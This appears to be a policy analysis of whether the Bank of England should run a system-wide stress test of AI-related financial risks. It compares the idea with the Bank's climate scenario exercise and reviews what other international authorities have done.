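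The Bank published the results in May 2022. If firms did not respond effectively, the losses would reduce their annual profits by roughly 10–15% on average. The Bank judged that firms could probably absorb these losses, and that acting early would cost them least. It did not use the results to set capital requirements. In a second round, it asked firms how they would change their businesses. This raised the possibility that many banks would withdraw from carbon-intensive companies at the same time, which no bank could see alone and which might leave those companies unable to pay for their move to cleaner methods.

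Firms had to find out where their customers' buildings were and how much carbon their corporate borrowers emitted, and many discovered that they lacked the data or relied heavily on outside suppliers' models. Firms' estimates varied a good deal, partly because they used different methods. The exercise was therefore more useful for improving firms' understanding of the risk than for its loss figures.

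Campaign groups argued that those loss figures were too low and that the Bank should have made banks hold more capital against the losses. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, argued more broadly that many of the climate models financial firms use left out tipping points and other severe effects, and so produced implausibly low estimates of the damage from extreme warming. The Bank's test also asked firms to assume that their balance sheets stayed the same, which made the answers easier to compare but excluded much of what firms would do over 30 years.

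An AI test could go wrong in the same way. If the scenario left out frozen bond markets or AI agents that sell together, low losses would be weak evidence that the financial system could withstand an AI crash, but the press would probably report that it could. The Bank would have to state clearly which dangers it had left out.

One way AI is harder to test than climate risk is that it changes faster. Firms had years to improve their climate data, and flood damage to a house in 2050 will be much like flood damage today. A survey of trading agents could be out of date within months. The Bank did not repeat its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario two years later, and a single AI test would lose its value much faster.

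### Arguments for a test

A firm may not know how much it has at stake in AI. In July the Bank told firms to look for new links between their investments, particularly between technology companies and the utilities that power them. Suppose a bank lends to a chip maker, a data centre owner and a power company, and each has a 5% chance of default. The chance that all three default is one in 8,000 if they are unrelated, but one in 20 if they all depend on the same AI developer and would fail with it.

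The Bank could look for such links without a stress test, by surveying AI lending. The private markets exercise produced valuable figures on companies' debts before any firm had seen the scenario. A survey would be quicker and cheaper than a stress test, and worth doing whatever the Bank chooses for the next SWES. But it would show only who has lent to whom, so the Bank would still have to ask firms what they would do to find out who would stop lending.

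Firms' reactions are the better reason for a SWES, because the same firm can make one crisis milder and another worse. Some evidence suggests that hedge funds bought gilts from LDI funds in the 2022 crisis, which they could do because the losses fell on others. After a fall in AI shares, hedge funds might be short of cash. The Bank found in July that hedge funds and LDI funds both borrow heavily against gilts of medium maturity, so if banks cut their lending to both, the funds could be selling similar bonds at the same time.

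The Bank may be able to study some of this without firms' help. After the first SWES, it said it would invest in its own ability to model the whole system, and by July 2026 it had tools that let staff simulate on demand how a shock spreads. These tools make a new SWES less necessary for hedge funds and gilts, which the Bank has already studied closely, but they help less with AI lenders or trading agents, because the Bank would have to guess how those behave.

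The third argument is that a SWES can fill some of the gaps in the Bank's data, because participants provide figures they do not normally report. The Bank has incomplete information on who ultimately owns gilts, on funds based abroad and on the risks hedge funds take. But participation is voluntary, and funds that prefer secrecy can decline. These could be the firms the Bank knows least about, which weakens the argument.

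### Arguments against, and the replies

UK banks have already come through tests harsher than the July scenario, which is the best-supported objection to a new test. It is a good reason not to run another bank capital test on AI shares alone. But the earlier tests measured banks' losses, not what hedge funds or pension schemes would sell, so it is a weak objection to a SWES.

A second objection is that there is too little history to tell how severe an AI scenario should be. The Bank of England says its staff compared the private markets scenario with the 2008 crisis, the shocks of the 2020s and the 2025 bank test when they wrote it. An AI scenario could be compared with past market falls too. US shares lost about half their value after the dotcom boom. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar computer models lost heavily within days as they all tried to sell the same shares. In the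 "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse.

None of these involved language models, and it would be wrong to treat them as forecasts. The Bank could instead ask how large a fall, or how much similarity between agents, would stop a market from working. It would not need to estimate how likely the shock is, but it would still have to judge whether the answer was plausible. For example, if gilts stopped trading only after shares had fallen by 90%, there would be little cause for concern.

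A more serious problem, which the Bank acknowledged in July, is that firms find it hard to anticipate what their AI systems will do, especially in markets where conditions can change quickly. A trader who fills in a questionnaire for an agent may only describe what the agent is supposed to do. Running the agents would give better answers, but only about the versions in use that day, and firms might be reluctant to reveal valuable trading methods.

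A reply from 15 firms that they did not know whether their agents would sell would still be useful, because it would give the Bank a strong reason to ask for better testing or tighter limits. But so few agents are trading that the Bank could learn this from its supervisors' ordinary conversations with firms. This objection is persuasive against a SWES only about agents in the next year or two, but much less so against one about AI company valuations.

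A test would also take a lot of staff time. If each of 46 participants assigned five people to it for a year, that would be 230 person-years of work, not counting the Bank's own staff. The largest UK banks are also due to face a full capital test in 2027, and some may take part in the CORST. Trade bodies have been fairly supportive of the current SWES. Michael Moore, the chief executive of UK Private Capital, said he understood why the Bank wanted to run it but that it should remain proportionate, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets* (2026). The private credit arm of AIMA, which represents hedge funds and private lenders, also supported the aims, but called the scenario "deliberately very severe" in AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026).

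That support might not extend to another large exercise straight afterwards. The Bank could reduce the burden by reusing its existing data and contacts and by inviting fewer firms. Ten hedge funds and five banks might cover most of the important activity in the gilt market, since a few funds do most of the borrowing there. But a smaller group would miss more of the indirect lending to AI companies, which is one of the main reasons for the test.

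Finally, the Bank could use the system-wide test for a risk other than AI. In November the FPC warned that risks from energy, government debt and AI financing could all hit at once, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Governments around the world are borrowing at record levels and relying more on investors who sell when prices move. A test of government bond markets would therefore be at least as easy to justify as a test of AI, and the Bank can do more to protect those markets.

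The Bank may not have to choose between AI and government bonds, because a test could start with an AI shock and study its effects on the government bond market. The drawback is that a broad scenario makes it hard to tell which shock caused which effect, as in the private markets exercise. The Bank could avoid this by asking firms to respond to the AI shock alone in the first round, then adding higher energy prices or doubts about public debt in the second.

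### AI scenarios at other authorities

By early December 2026, none of the main international authorities seems to have announced a system-wide test of AI that involves financial firms. They have published a lot of analysis, and some have estimated how a fall in AI share prices would affect the economy.

In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 2.2-point drop in the Bank's July scenario, but the IMF modelled a milder shock and its figure is for the whole world. The IMF has also examined AI-enabled cyberattacks and, like the Bank, warned about many firms relying on the same suppliers. In a separate analysis of payments, it noted that AI agents can respond differently to the same request, while payment systems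 need to produce the same result every time.

Central Banking reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed the danger of an AI bubble at its autumn meetings. The Fed's annual test of large American banks usually assumes that a global recession, rather than AI, causes share prices to fall by around half. Like the Bank's capital test, it covers only banks.

The European Central Bank gave AI a large place in its November 2026 Financial Stability Review, whose contents list includes studies of how AI companies use debt, the growing share of large technology companies in the euro bond market, and the links between AI and cyberattacks. None of these studies is a stress test, but the ECB has used a testing method that would suit AI. In 2026 it had about 110 banks work backwards from a fall of at least 3 percentage points in their main capital ratio to geopolitical events that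 could cause it. The authorities could similarly ask each bank what would have to happen to AI companies to cause such a fall. This would uncover weaknesses that they had not thought of, but every bank would describe a different crisis, so the results would be hard to combine.

The Financial Stability Board has concentrated on firms' own controls. It consulted in June on its practices for adopting AI, and is also trying to find out how much national authorities know about investors' borrowing in government bond markets. Better data on this borrowing would help any country wanting to run an AI test.

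The Bank has good reason to run a system-wide AI test jointly with authorities abroad. US authorities can see more of the lending to American AI companies, while the Bank knows more about gilts and the London operations of global banks. In Project Logos, the Bank, the Bundesbank and the BIS are already working together on simulated trading agents. A joint test with real firms would be much harder, because the authorities would have to agree on a scenario and on how to share firms' confidential answers. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board and could propose a joint test there, but he does not seem to have done so.
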